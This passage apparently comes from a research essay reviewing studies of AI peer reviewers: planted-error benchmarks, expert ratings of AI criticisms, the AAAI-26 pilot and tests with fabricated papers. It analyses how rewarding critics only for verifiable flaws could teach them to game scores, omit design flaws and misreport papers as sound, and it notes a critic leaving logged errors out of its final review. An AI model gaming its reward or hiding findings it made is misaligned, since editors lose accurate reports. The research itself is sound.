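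The long prompt also changed the format and the task. A referee report is a letter in which the writer is expected to comment on interpretation, scope and presentation as well as errors. The long prompt's format was more like an audit, with checklists to complete. A separate model then extracted the clear-cut flags from each review, and these may have been easier to separate in one format than in the other. The halving is therefore weak evidence for displacement. A better test would keep the format and the general checklist the same, and add or remove only the mathematical and numerical checks.

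The 471-word prompt provides somewhat better evidence, because known errors went unreported. It raised detection of mathematical errors in all eight comparisons but lowered detection of general errors in four. In astrophysics, Gemini's detection rate for general errors fell from 26.7% to 11.1%. Each rate is based on about 45 errors, so the smaller drops represent only two or three errors. The long prompt, which also explained how to look for general issues, more than reversed the drops. It seems that a critic may neglect errors that its instructions barely describe, and that describing them better can fix this.

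Zubeldia and colleagues also tested whether an obvious error draws attention away from the others in the same copy. Critics found 47% of errors when the most obvious of the other three was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. These rates did not differ measurably. But every altered copy contained four errors, so the test can't show whether critics would have found a larger share of errors if each copy had contained only one.

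### Code tools and separate modules

In astrophysics papers, giving Claude Opus 4.7 code tools while keeping the long prompt raised its detection of numerical errors by 12.0 points and of mathematical errors by 16.4. Its detection of general errors fell by 2.6 points, which could easily be chance. In machine learning papers, which contained fewer equations, the tools made no clear difference to its detection of any type of error.

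This is mild evidence against the idea that easier checking draws effort away from everything else. Access to tools also did not help by itself. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code wrote no scripts while reading the astrophysics papers, and it found fewer errors overall than the same model without tools.

Zubeldia and colleagues' own reviewer, Skepthical, gives the different kinds of checking to separate modules. Its numerical module would handle the invented trial's wrong total like this:

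1. Two models from different companies each list numerical statements to check and quote the passage they come from.
2. A program keeps only the statements on which both agree.
3. A third model reads each quoted passage and reports the number printed there, without seeing what the first two reported.
4. If the numbers match, a Python function adds up the rows and compares the sum with the printed total.

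Another module checks equations with computer algebra, and a third downloads cited papers to check whether they support the claims attributed to them. If Skepthical raised the problem of the two hospitals, it would probably do so through the general module, where several models read the whole paper.

Skepthical's division of labour resembles the one in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where one worker gets the measurable tasks and another gets the rest. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 82.2% of general errors, while Claude Code with the long prompt found 55.6%. Skepthical's false-flag rates were also low, at 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. But it combines models from three companies and makes many more calls, so the division of labour may not explain the gain. GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt came within two percentage points of Skepthical's overall detection rate in both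 fields, although it raised far more false flags.

The modules also overlapped more than their names suggest. Skepthical's astrophysics reviews identified 31 of the planted mathematical errors, but the mathematics module's section identified only seven of them. The general module found most of the others. This suggests that reading a paper broadly doesn't always compete with looking for checkable errors, and can evidently help.

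### Errors that break a main claim

Many of the errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' papers would not change the conclusions. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted only errors meant to invalidate a main claim. They took papers accepted at ICML in 2025 and had a language model list each paper's main claims, then rewrite one or more passages to undermine one of those claims. The error had to be a conceptual flaw that fitted the surrounding text and that a reader could detect from the text alone.

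To remove easy errors, the team then had a fresh copy of the model that planted each error search the altered paper for it, and discarded any error the copy found. Only 7% of the 9,154 errors that GPT-5 generated passed this and the earlier filters. The final set has 713 altered papers, each with one error.

Five models then searched these papers, and each could return up to ten passages ranked by importance. GPT-5 did best, locating 39.1% of the errors. Its top three passages contained only 19.2%, so about half of the fatal errors it found were ranked fourth or lower. A limit of three passages would have left those errors out of its report.

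These results show that many serious errors are checkable in principle, but they understate how often a critic would find ordinary errors, because the team kept only the hard cases. The results also come from 2025 models. The scoring was lenient in that a model could get credit for pointing to the right passage without correctly explaining the error.

### Which types of error critics miss

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), models found small mechanical slips least often, the opposite of what we would expect if they were naturally drawn to them. The benchmark used papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics, with four types of planted error. Surface errors were local changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign or a different number. The others were false claims, broken reasoning and experimental errors such as reversed causality.

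The table shows the percentage of each type found by GPT-5.5 with a single prompt, by GPT-5.5 inside OpenAIReview, and by the commercial system Reviewer3. OpenAIReview goes through a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims.

| Planted error | GPT-5.5, single prompt | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | Reviewer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 67.0 | 85.2 | 35.4 |
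| False claim | 67.0 | 83.3 | 28.1 |
| Reasoning | 60.0 | 70.0 | 10.0 |
| Surface mathematics | 45.8 | 47.3 | 18.8 |

GPT-5.5 missed more than half of the surface errors in both setups. An untrained model therefore seems to have much room to improve on the errors that a script could most easily confirm, and a reward for verified detections would encourage that improvement. But the ranking depends partly on how a team creates the errors. GPT-5.5 found at least 73% of the mathematical errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' papers with every prompt. Nguyen and colleagues also judged seven of 40 planted errors in a sample to be ambiguous or not errors, and these were concentrated among changed numbers and false empirical claims.

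The high score for experimental errors is weaker evidence that critics can find design flaws than it seems. A model planted these errors by editing the text, and it had to explain how a careful reader could verify each one from the paper alone. A second model rejected edits that looked like typos or didn't create a real error. An edit that passed might reverse cause and effect in one sentence while the rest of the paper states them correctly. That error is checkable because the correct version is still in the paper.

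The benchmark also favours long reviews, because it measures recall without precision. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made about 19 comments per paper on a separate set of conference papers, while Reviewer3 made about seven. Reviewer3 is meant to report only the most important problems, so Nguyen and colleagues caution that its low recall may not reflect its full value.

Public users of OpenAIReview saw 27,587 comments across 1,360 reviews, or about 20 per review. They voted on 690 of the comments (2.5%), liking 407 and disliking 283. A language model then assigned a likely reason to each dislike. It classed 109 of the disliked comments as false and 49 as nitpicks, so false comments seem to have annoyed voters more often. Because so few comments received a vote, these counts are a poor estimate of how many were nitpicks overall.

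Another comparison suggests that minor comments are a poor indicator of a paper's quality. Nguyen and colleagues paired weak conference papers with strong ones, judged by citations, awards and review scores, and compared how many comments each received from OpenAIReview. The weaker paper usually received more major and moderate comments. But three of the four cheaper models were no more likely than chance to give the weaker paper more minor comments, and one of them tended to give more to the stronger paper.

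### Choosing a critic by its score on planted errors

A missing control is hard to plant by changing a sentence. When a team changes a total from 100 to 101, the total no longer matches the rows above it. In the invented trial's report, by contrast, nothing contradicts the use of two hospitals. A team can remove something a study needs and record the omission, but these four studies mostly plant or look for errors that conflict with the rest of the text.

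Zubeldia and colleagues say that their benchmark leaves out missing controls and the adequacy of experiments because these are harder to measure and usually have no clear right answer. Xi and colleagues separate fatal errors from "limitations" such as a lack of thorough ablations, and they discarded edits that only drew attention to a limitation the paper already had. Bianchi and colleagues told their checker to ignore experimental design. Nguyen and colleagues come closest to including design, but they include only errors that a reader can verify from the text.

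Choosing a critic by its score on such a benchmark creates the same bias as training on one. Suppose a critic finds 60% of planted errors and half of all design flaws with one prompt, but 70% of planted errors and a tenth of design flaws with another. The second prompt scores higher, and the score doesn't reflect the extra design flaws the critic misses. Choosing once between two prompts is much weaker pressure than a long training run, but a developer who keeps rewriting a prompt and keeping the highest-scoring version could gradually get a similar result.

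Gemini's results in astrophysics show how this could happen even with errors that the benchmark includes. Moving from the one-sentence prompt to the 471-word prompt raised its overall detection rate from 11.9% to 20.9%, so a developer who looked only at the total would choose the longer prompt. But its detection of general errors fell by more than half, and its false-flag rate rose from 7.0% to 27.3%. A developer could see this problem in the separate scores for each type of error and the results on clean copies, but there is no such score for design flaws.

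Nguyen and colleagues warn that the language models used to plant and filter errors may favour mistakes that are obvious to language models, which would make the critics' recall look too high. Xi and colleagues' filter creates the opposite bias by removing errors that the planting model could find. Neither method reproduces the mix of mistakes that researchers make.

Selecting on checkable errors probably does less harm when choosing between models than between prompts. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found more errors of every type than Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini in both fields, so the best model on mathematics was also the best on general issues. If skill at finding design flaws follows the same pattern, a benchmark without design flaws could still identify the best model. It would be less reliable for choosing prompts, because a new prompt can redirect a model's attention without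 making it more capable.

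## How experts rate the criticisms AI reviewers make

Showing that training has pushed a critic toward nitpicks requires knowing how much general-purpose models already nitpick. Experts' ratings of whole reviews come closer to measuring this than tests with planted errors, which only check whether a critic finds certain flaws. The critics in these rating studies are mostly general-purpose models, and none is known to have been rewarded for verified flaws in papers.

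### Reviews of 82 Nature-family papers

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers that later appeared in *Nature* or its sister journals. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They could read the supplementary files, run the papers' code and search the web.

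For each flag, the scientist answered up to three questions:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated?
2. If so, is it significant, only marginally significant (a typo, for example), or so minor that the review would be better without it?
3. If it is at least marginally significant, is there enough evidence for it?

On average across papers, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met the highest standard on all three questions, compared with 53.1% of Claude's and 50.2% of Gemini's. The scientists also picked the best and worst human review of each paper, and these scored 48.2% and 36.2%. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human reviewer was statistically significant.

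The next table is calculated from the study's counts and leaves out the question about evidence. A criticism counts as a nitpick if the scientist rated it correct but less than significant.

| Reviewer | Correct and significant | Nitpick | False or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 50.0% | 43.5% | 6.4% |
| Lowest-rated human | 32.7% | 53.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 28.1% | 13.1% |
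| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 29.7% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 54.1% | 28.5% | 17.4% |

The AI reviewers nitpicked less than even the best human reviewers. About a third of their correct criticisms were minor, compared with nearly half of the top-rated humans'. But the AI reviewers' criticisms were wrong at least twice as often.

The split between significant and minor is the least reliable part of the table. When two scientists rated the same flag, they agreed on its significance 60% of the time and on its correctness 86% of the time. A flag counts as "significant" if addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper, so it can be significant without undermining a main claim.

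Top-rated human reviewers also raised more flags than GPT-5.2, which the shares don't show. Their average review contained about 5.2 significant flags and 4.6 nitpicks, while GPT-5.2's contained about 2.4 and 1.1. Together, the three AI reviewers raised only 59% of the human flags that met all three standards. Kim and colleagues did not label flags as checkable or not, so we can't tell whether the flags the AI reviewers missed were mostly about study design.

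### What the prompt asked for

This result is partly due to the prompt. Each model was asked for at most five flags, sorted by importance, and could return none. The models were told that each flag should point out a major issue and that they should not focus on minor or cosmetic problems. They were also told that domain experts would check their claims, and were asked to do a final pass to make sure every flag was correct and significant.

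Kim and colleagues say the five-flag limit holds the AI reviewers to a stricter standard. It does for coverage, but I doubt it does for the share of flags that are good. A reviewer who has twelve points and submits only the best five will usually have a higher share of good ones than one who submits all twelve. Journal reviewers are generally free to add small corrections at the end of a report, and nobody removed these before the scientists rated the criticisms.

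The study did not test a looser prompt, but its benchmark, PeerReview Bench, gives some idea of what might happen. The benchmark covers 78 of the papers and uses a language model instead of the scientists to rate flags. Precision is the share of flags that meet all three standards, and recall is the share of fully approved human flags that the critic also raises.

| Critic | Flags per paper | Precision | Recall |
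|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, at most 5 flags | 3.60 | 93.8% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.4, at most 15 flags | 7.35 | 95.5% | 42.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, at most 5 flags | 4.73 | 71.5% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenAIReview, no limit | 18.64 | 57.6% | 41.0% |

Raising the limit for GPT-5.4 doubled the number of flags it made and greatly improved its recall without lowering precision. So the limit alone probably didn't keep the nitpicks out. GPT-5.4 made only half as many flags as the higher limit allowed, perhaps because it was instructed to report only significant problems.

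Opus 4.7 behaved differently inside OpenAIReview, the system that goes through a paper passage by passage. It wrote four times as many flags but covered only two percentage points more of the human reviewers' list. Flags that met the standard rose from about 3.4 per paper to 10.7, and flags that failed it rose from roughly 1.3 to 7.9. Many of the extra flags may therefore be good ones that the human reviewers didn't raise, though the increase looks like flag inflation when judged by recall. Nobody had retrained the model.

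The automatic ratings seem too generous, at least to some models. They give GPT-5.2 a precision of 88.9%, compared with 60.0% from the scientists' ratings. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the two figures are close, at 53.4% and 50.2%. Comparisons between two settings of the same model are therefore safer than comparisons between models.

### Fewer nitpicks, but harsher ones

Kim and colleagues also sorted the scientists' written comments and found 16 recurring weaknesses of AI reviewers, such as being too critical of minor issues. The comments and the ratings seem to conflict because they measure different things.

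The two most common complaints were that an AI reviewer ignored the norms of the field (54 comments) and that its demands were too harsh, out of scope or unrealistic (46). Even if each of these 100 comments was about a different flag, they would cover only about 7% of the 1,377 ratings the scientists gave to AI flags. Reviews can easily have a fault this often and still be better on average. Kim and colleagues didn't similarly count human reviewers' faults, so the comments can't show that people nitpick less.

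Many of the experts' comments are also about the AI reviewers exaggerating. In one ecology paper, the main variables explained between 5% and 36% of the variation in biodiversity, depending on the statistical model. Claude Opus 4.5 called the models weakly predictive. The scientist replied that 36% was impressive, and that the AI didn't understand "how hard ecology is". Another scientist called a criticism of an overgeneralized claim "harsh, but correct". Experts can rate a criticism like that as correct and significant and still complain about its tone.

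These criticisms mostly ask for more validation, more documentation or a narrower conclusion, and a script could confirm few of them. A reward for verified detections should instead encourage complaints about wrong totals or inconsistent symbols.

One criticism given as an example of harshness may describe a real design flaw. A brain-imaging study used gene activity and other measurements from healthy people to explain abnormalities in patients, whose measurements might differ. The scientist agreed that the criticism was accurate but called it non-constructive because the authors couldn't realistically fix the problem.

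The same could be said of the two hospitals in the invented trial. The scientists were asked whether a point was "constructive to enhance the paper", so they might give a low significance rating to a fatal flaw that no revision can fix. If so, such ratings would undercount some of the flaws that matter most here.

The AI reviewers did find faults in methods, such as missing validation data. Statistical and methodological rigour was their most frequently mentioned strength, with 45 of 132 positive comments. However, all 82 papers were eventually published, so probably few had fatal design flaws for a critic to miss.

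### PRISM and the order of flaws

*PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviews with those of five AI reviewing systems on 600 machine learning papers. Three of the systems use models fine-tuned for reviewing, so they are a less clean baseline than the models in the Nature-family study. A language model extracted the flaws from each review, discarded those it judged invalid and labelled the rest critical or minor. The reference list combined the valid flaws from the human and AI reviews.

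| Reviewer | Critical flaws found | Minor flaws found | Prioritization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 31.1% | 25.3% | 0.975 |
| CycleReviewer | 22.3% | 17.9% | 0.969 |
| DeepReview | 34.9% | 23.1% | 0.967 |
| Reviewer2 | 64.4% | 47.0% | 0.972 |
| SEA-E | 19.7% | 20.8% | 0.984 |
| TreeReview | 24.5% | 31.6% | 0.977 |

The prioritization score measures whether critical flaws come before minor ones. A critical flaw has a weight of 2 and a minor flaw a weight of 1. Each weight is divided by log₂(position + 1), so that flaws near the top count more. The sum is divided by the sum for the best possible order. All the reviewers, including the humans, scored about 0.97.

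This sounds reassuring, but the score could hardly detect the drift that people worry about. Suppose a review of the invented trial contains one critical flag, about the two hospitals, and nine minor ones, all valid:

| Review | Score |
|---|---|
| Hospitals first, then nine minor flags | 1.00 |
| Hospitals second | 0.93 |
| Random order, on average | 0.90 |
| Hospitals last | 0.87 |
| Nine minor flags, hospitals left out | 1.00 |
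| Hospitals first, then forty minor flags | 1.00 |

The score depends only on the order of the flaws in the review, so a critic that stops mentioning the hospitals gets a perfect score. A critic can also add thirty-one more nitpicks and keep its perfect score, as long as it puts them at the end. Putting nitpicks ahead of a serious flaw does lower the score, but by at most 0.13.

The two recall columns, one for critical flaws and one for minor flaws, would be a better test. If training led a reviewer to report minor flaws in place of critical ones, its recall should fall for critical flaws and rise for minor ones. TreeReview already finds a larger share of the minor flaws than of the critical ones. About 26% of its effort also goes to clarity and formatting, compared with about 7% to 14% for the other AI systems. TreeReview works by prompting a model with a branching series of questions, so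 a reward for verified flaws can't be the reason for either result.

Recall is also limited, because a flaw that every reviewer misses never gets onto the reference list. The severity labels are shaky too, since experts and the language model agreed on them only weakly (a kappa of 0.33). Phan and colleagues point out that the labels were never more than one step apart, but the scale has only two levels, so a larger gap was impossible.

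PRISM also found that all the invented flaws were minor. CycleReviewer had the highest rate, with invented flaws making up about 16% of the flaws it reported, compared with about 4% for Reviewer2. If this held generally, AI reviewers would waste readers' time with invented flaws but would rarely accuse a sound paper of a fatal error.

I suspect this result has more to do with the labels. PRISM's judge may have labelled flaws as minor after classifying them as nonexistent. In the Nature-family study, Claude Opus 4.5 claimed that an air-pollution paper hadn't corrected for a known bias in its climate models. The paper contained a calibration procedure for this, but the flaw would have been serious if it had been real.

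### The AAAI-26 pilot

The AI reviewers in these two studies did not help decide which papers to accept. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, the organizers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers in full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which used GPT-5 to assess each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. The system then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it.

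Authors and committee members could rate both kinds of review by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The table shows how much higher the average was for AI reviews.

| Statement about the review | AI minus human |
|---|---|
| Accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| Gave useful suggestions for research design | +0.49 |
| Overemphasized minor issues | +0.38 |
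| Made technical errors itself | +0.22 |

Respondents thought the AI reviews were better than human reviews at finding technical errors and more inclined to dwell on small points, but they also thought the AI reviews gave better advice on research design. Still, 49% of the committee members who answered agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, while 14% disagreed.

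In the written comments, the most frequent complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Nitpicking was another common complaint. Some respondents also mentioned poor judgement of how serious a flaw was, which is a separate problem from misjudging a paper's importance. One author wrote that the review tended toward exhaustive checklists and didn't identify which issues mattered most.

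The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from an AI. Committee members supplied 71% of the ratings of AI reviews, but authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews. Authors may well be harder on the people who reviewed their papers. Biswas and colleagues report that the differences were larger among authors, so the pooled figures depend partly on who answered.

GPT-5 seemed to nitpick more than human reviewers at AAAI-26, but its successor, GPT-5.2, nitpicked less than human reviewers in the Nature-family study. The instructions are a likely reason. The AAAI system devoted a whole stage to presentation and had to produce a detailed list of weaknesses, while the prompt in the Nature-family study ruled out cosmetic points. The models, fields and questions also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

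Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 planted errors. It found 75% of the evaluation errors, such as missing baselines and metrics, and 76% of the correctness errors. GPT-5 with a single prompt found 52% and 61%, respectively. A missing baseline is fairly close to a design flaw, so this is some evidence that a general-purpose model can look for both design flaws and correctness errors without sacrificing one for the other.

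However, the final reviews sometimes left out errors that an earlier stage had found. The significance stage caught 53% of the errors planted in a paper's claims to significance, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%. Two people who checked seven of these errors agreed that only three deserved a mention, so the omissions may not have mattered much.

### What would tie nitpicking to the reward

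If a deployed critic fills its reviews with nitpicks, the cause might be a reward for verified detections, a prompt that asks for thoroughness, or a system that checks every passage separately. The model may also have learned the habit from human reviews. In the Nature-family study, experts rated flags from the top- and lowest-rated human reviewers as nitpicks about half the time, and nobody had paid those reviewers per confirmed error. The human reviews in PaperCritic's training data were also full of minor points.

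Even a low rate of nitpicks wouldn't rule out that the reward encourages them, because a strict prompt could be hiding the effect. General-purpose models also aren't a clean baseline, because their developers have probably used verifiable rewards for maths and code, which could already have shaped how the models criticize papers.

Finding the cause would take a before-and-after test with a second trained copy whose reward also covers design flaws. If the prompt and papers stay the same, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

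| Critic | Design flaws reported | Checkable flaws reported | Nitpicks per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 60% | 4 |
| After, rewarded for checkable flaws only | 35% | 85% | 9 |
| After, rewarded for design flaws as well | 48% | 83% | 8 |

Recall of design flaws fell by 15 points in the first trained copy and by 2 in the second. The 13-point difference can be attributed to leaving design flaws out of the reward. An editor would see only the first trained copy, and so could not calculate this difference.

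Nitpicks increased by five per paper in one copy and by four in the other, so leaving design flaws out of the reward explains only about one of the five. The other four could come from training in general or from the reward for each flag, which both copies received. A third copy, with a reward that doesn't grow with the number of flags, would help separate these explanations.

The experts who grade the flags shouldn't know which copy wrote them. It would also be worth running each copy with two prompts, one like the Nature-family prompt and one that just asks for a review. With a limit of five flags, the number of nitpicks couldn't rise from four to nine.

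For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 50% to 40%, the trainer would need nearly 400 known design flaws in each condition, or fewer if every copy reviews the same papers. PeerReview Bench could supply some of these flaws once someone has marked which human flags on its reference list a checker could confirm.

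## When the absence of a flag is read as soundness

Suppose a revision of the pneumonia trial paper corrects the printed total, leaving the separate hospitals as the only flaw. A critic that reports only checkable errors then returns an empty list. An editor might take that list to mean the paper is sound. Training might also have taught the critic to call papers like this one sound. Clearer reports could correct the editor's mistake, but a critic that has learned the wrong verdict needs different training.

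### What an empty list tells an editor

Bayes' rule shows how far an empty list should change the editor's mind. Let q be the probability that a paper has a certain kind of flaw, before the critic reads it. Let d be the critic's detection rate for that kind of flaw, and f the probability that it raises such a flag when the flaw isn't there. If the critic raises no flag, the probability of the flaw becomes:

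q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

Suppose 30% of similar papers have a fatal design flaw, and the critic detects 10% of these flaws and falsely flags 2% of the other papers. Out of 1,000 papers, it raises no design flag on 270 of the 300 flawed ones and 686 of the 700 others. So 270 of the 956 unflagged papers, or 28%, have a fatal design flaw. The table compares this with arithmetic slips, assuming that half of all papers have one and that the critic detects 90% of them and again falsely flags 2% of the other papers.

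| | Fatal design flaw | Arithmetic slip |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the critic reads the paper | 30% | 50% |
| Probability if the critic raises no flag | 28% | 9% |
| Probability if the critic raises a flag | 68% | 98% |

If the critic flags no design flaw, an editor who assumes that it detects design flaws as reliably as slips would put the probability of one at 4%, when it is actually 28%. The critic would have to detect about 88% of design flaws for the absence of a flag to lower that probability to 5%.

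Training can make this worse without visibly changing the report. If the critic detects half of all design flaws before training, there is an 18% chance of a design flaw when its list is empty. If training on checkable flaws lowers its detection rate to 10%, that chance rises to 28%.

One objection is that careful authors probably make fewer mistakes of every kind, so clean arithmetic should count in favour of the design. Suppose half of papers contain a slip, and 40% of those have a fatal design flaw, compared with 20% of the rest. An empty list then lowers the probability of a fatal design flaw from 30% to about 20%, which is a real improvement but still leaves about one paper in five with such a flaw. The link may be weaker than these figures assume. Nguyen and colleagues found that the number of minor comments on a conference paper was a poor guide to its quality.

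### How a critic could learn the wrong verdict

Rewarding a critic only for the number of verified flaws it finds doesn't teach it to call a paper sound, because an empty critique earns 0 whether the paper is good or bad. But a trainer might want the critic to say when a paper is clean, if only to stop it from inventing flaws. An obvious way to do this is to give a reward of 1 for the verdict "no issues" whenever the checker finds none.

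In the corrected trial, a script adds up the age groups, recalculates the death rates and finds nothing wrong. The critic therefore gets a reward of 1 for answering "No issues" and nothing for explaining the problem with the hospitals. The trial becomes a training example of a sound paper, as does every other paper whose only flaws are in its design.

The same thing happens if the checker occasionally recognizes design flaws. In the earlier calculation, the critic was 90% sure of the problem with the hospitals, but a flag about it had only a 9% chance of being confirmed, so "no issues" would earn the reward 91% of the time. If the trainer asked for the probability that the paper is free of issues and rewarded accurate answers, the critic's best answer would be 91%, even though its own estimate is 10%.

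Another version of the trial could have the same numbers but randomly assign patients within each hospital. The checker would treat the two papers almost identically, so the reward gives the critic little reason to distinguish them. But Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles suggest that training on bad labels may change what a critic reports more than what it can recognize.

An easy precaution is to make the label state only what the checker established, such as "no errors found in the sums", which is true of both versions of the trial. Researchers would still need to test whether a critic trained on this narrow label gives a broader verdict when an editor asks if the paper is sound.

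As far as we know, the reviewers tested in the studies below weren't trained on such labels, so the studies can only show what critics do without this pressure. They also measure different things. A reviewer can fail to mention a flaw without endorsing the paper, so testing the prediction that flawed work will pass for sound requires a positive judgement, such as a high soundness score or a recommendation to accept.

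### Deleted information

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. A first set was too easy, so Litvak made some of the later errors by deleting information whose absence a careful reviewer should notice. One deletion removed a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis needed, and another removed the explanation of how a study calculated its main outcome.

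GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort caught the most errors, 71, and Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one of these, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about preregistration (committing to an analysis in advance) and about having reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried several analyses and published the one that gave the result they wanted.

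The invented trial could have the same problem. If its methods section left out where the patients came from, a critic would have no sentence about the two hospitals to object to and could only ask where each group was recruited.

Litvak's result shows that the systems missed flaws, but not that they judged the papers sound, because the benchmark doesn't score verdicts on whole papers. It also doesn't measure false flags, and systems that wrote more comments tended to catch more errors. A language model matched the comments to the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of the errors and matches by hand. The seven omissions also may not be serious, because when Litvak deleted the original study's disclosures, readers had less reason to trust the study but its quality didn't change.

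### When the reasoning no longer holds

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether a review becomes more negative when a paper's argument no longer holds together. They started with 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing. For each, a model mapped which results supported which conclusions, and which conclusions supported the main finding. It then broke one of these links, for example by:

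- turning a claim about correlation into one about causation
- adding an improvement that no experiment had measured to a conclusion
- weakening a result so that it no longer supported the conclusion

This produced 391 papers with broken reasoning. The team also made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling or a different layout, because a reviewer's output can vary even when a paper's content stays the same. They compared reviews of both kinds with reviews of the originals. If the reviewers noticed the broken reasoning, their reviews should have contained more comments on soundness, fewer positive statements and lower scores.

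For every reviewer tested, broken reasoning and harmless edits had statistically indistinguishable effects on all three measures. The reviewers included prompted models up to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, two models fine-tuned for reviewing and a multi-agent system. As a control, Dycke and Gurevych wrote reviews that mentioned the planted problem and lowered the score. Their measures detected the difference, so the method can pick up a reaction of that size.

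This is closer to a test of the prediction than Litvak's, because a score is a judgement of the whole paper. But Dycke and Gurevych measured changes in scores, and a score that stays at 4 out of 10 after the reasoning breaks is not an endorsement. Reviews also varied a lot, which could hide a small drop, and some of the edits might deserve only a small drop, since a paper can overstate one finding and still make a useful contribution. The result shows that the flaws had no measurable effect on these reviewers' judgements, but not that the reviewers thought the flawed papers were sound.

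Detection has probably improved since then, but not by enough to make a missing flag reassuring. *ProReviewer*, one of the trained critics described earlier, found 27% of the errors in 115 of Dycke and Gurevych's altered papers, more than any other system in the comparison. Some errors appeared in its working log but not in its final review, so an editor who sees only the review can't tell whether the critic missed an error or found it and left it out.

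In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) removed or obscured important details from the methods of 508 accepted papers and had GPT-4o review both versions. The average soundness score didn't change, while the presentation score fell slightly but significantly. GPT-4o apparently treated the missing details as a writing problem. The test resembles Litvak's deletions and has the same limit as Dycke and Gurevych's test, since an unchanged score isn't necessarily a high one.

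### Accepting fabricated papers

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had a model write papers about experiments that never took place. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) scored the papers, and the average score determined whether the panel accepted them. The team set one threshold to match the 32% acceptance rate of the ICLR 2025 conference, and a looser one at the score above which real submissions had at least an even chance of acceptance.

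The fabricated papers had no evidence behind them and came in six varieties. Depending on the variety, the panel accepted 32% to 67% of them at the stricter threshold and 49% to 82% at the looser one. They did at least as well as real submissions.

But reviewers sometimes accepted a paper even after describing a serious flaw in it. In the variety with the highest acceptance rate, at least one model raised a concern about research integrity in 39.5% of the papers. When o3 raised such a concern, it still gave the paper an acceptance-level score between 26% and 52% of the time, depending on the variety. These cases don't fit the prediction that a critic will accept a paper because it has found no checkable flaw. They suggest that better detection won't help much unless the critic's verdict depends on what it detects.

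Jiang and colleagues then told the models to check for fabrication as part of the review. They used 50 fabricated papers and 50 real ones. The share of papers with a concern from at least one model rose from 57% to 86%, but acceptances at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. (These figures pool the real and fabricated papers, so some of the added acceptances may have been deserved.)

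Fabrication is an unusually hard test because a reviewer who sees only the text can't confirm that an experiment took place. The study had no human reviewers to compare with the models, and some of the accepted papers might have persuaded people too. The models are also more than a year old.

In *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026), six autonomous research systems tried to produce papers from the ideas in eight award-winning papers. They finished 45, of which 37 were long enough to review. Three automated reviewers accepted ten, and each of those ten then went to three human reviewers with research experience in machine learning.

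In 59% of their reviews, the human reviewers identified fabricated or unsupported claims, and their ratings were mostly between borderline reject and reject. The abstract's wording makes it easy to misread the figure as 59% of the accepted papers, which is impossible with ten papers. *RECLAIM* (2026), a later benchmark of whether AI agents can reproduce published claims, also describes it as a share of the human reviews.

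The automated reviewers accepted all ten papers, which is a positive judgement of unsound work. However, they had rejected 27 others, and their soundness scores correlated with the human ones at 0.77 across the ten papers. They seem to have had a reasonable idea of which papers were weaker but accepted papers that were still too weak. The human reviewers knew that AI systems had written the papers, which may have made them harsher, and nobody checked the underlying experiments.

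One of the accepted papers had placeholders where the names of its dataset and metrics should have been. All three human reviewers gave it the lowest possible rating. A text search could have found the placeholders, so the paper was accepted despite having checkable flaws. A critic rewarded for verified detections would probably have caught them and reached a better verdict.

Some models give high scores to almost everything. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open models review submissions to ICLR 2026. Their average scores were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group, including rejected papers, while human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. The models found only 12.1% of the errors planted in a subset of the papers, or 22.2% when the prompt told them to verify the content. When a model's scores vary this little, a high score is weak evidence that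 a paper is sound.

### Judging a design by itself

The most direct test of soundness verdicts here is *SoundnessBench*, by Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026). They extracted 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, keeping the hypothesis and planned experiments but leaving out the results. With no results to recalculate, a model had to judge whether the experiments could test the hypothesis. The invented trial would fit this format.

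The labels came from the soundness scores that conference reviewers gave the full papers. The team kept only papers whose reviewers largely agreed, and dropped those with middling scores. Twelve models then rated each proposal high or low in soundness. The table shows their average and the results for two of them. In the strict prompt, the team told the models to choose "low" unless the idea and design were clearly strong.

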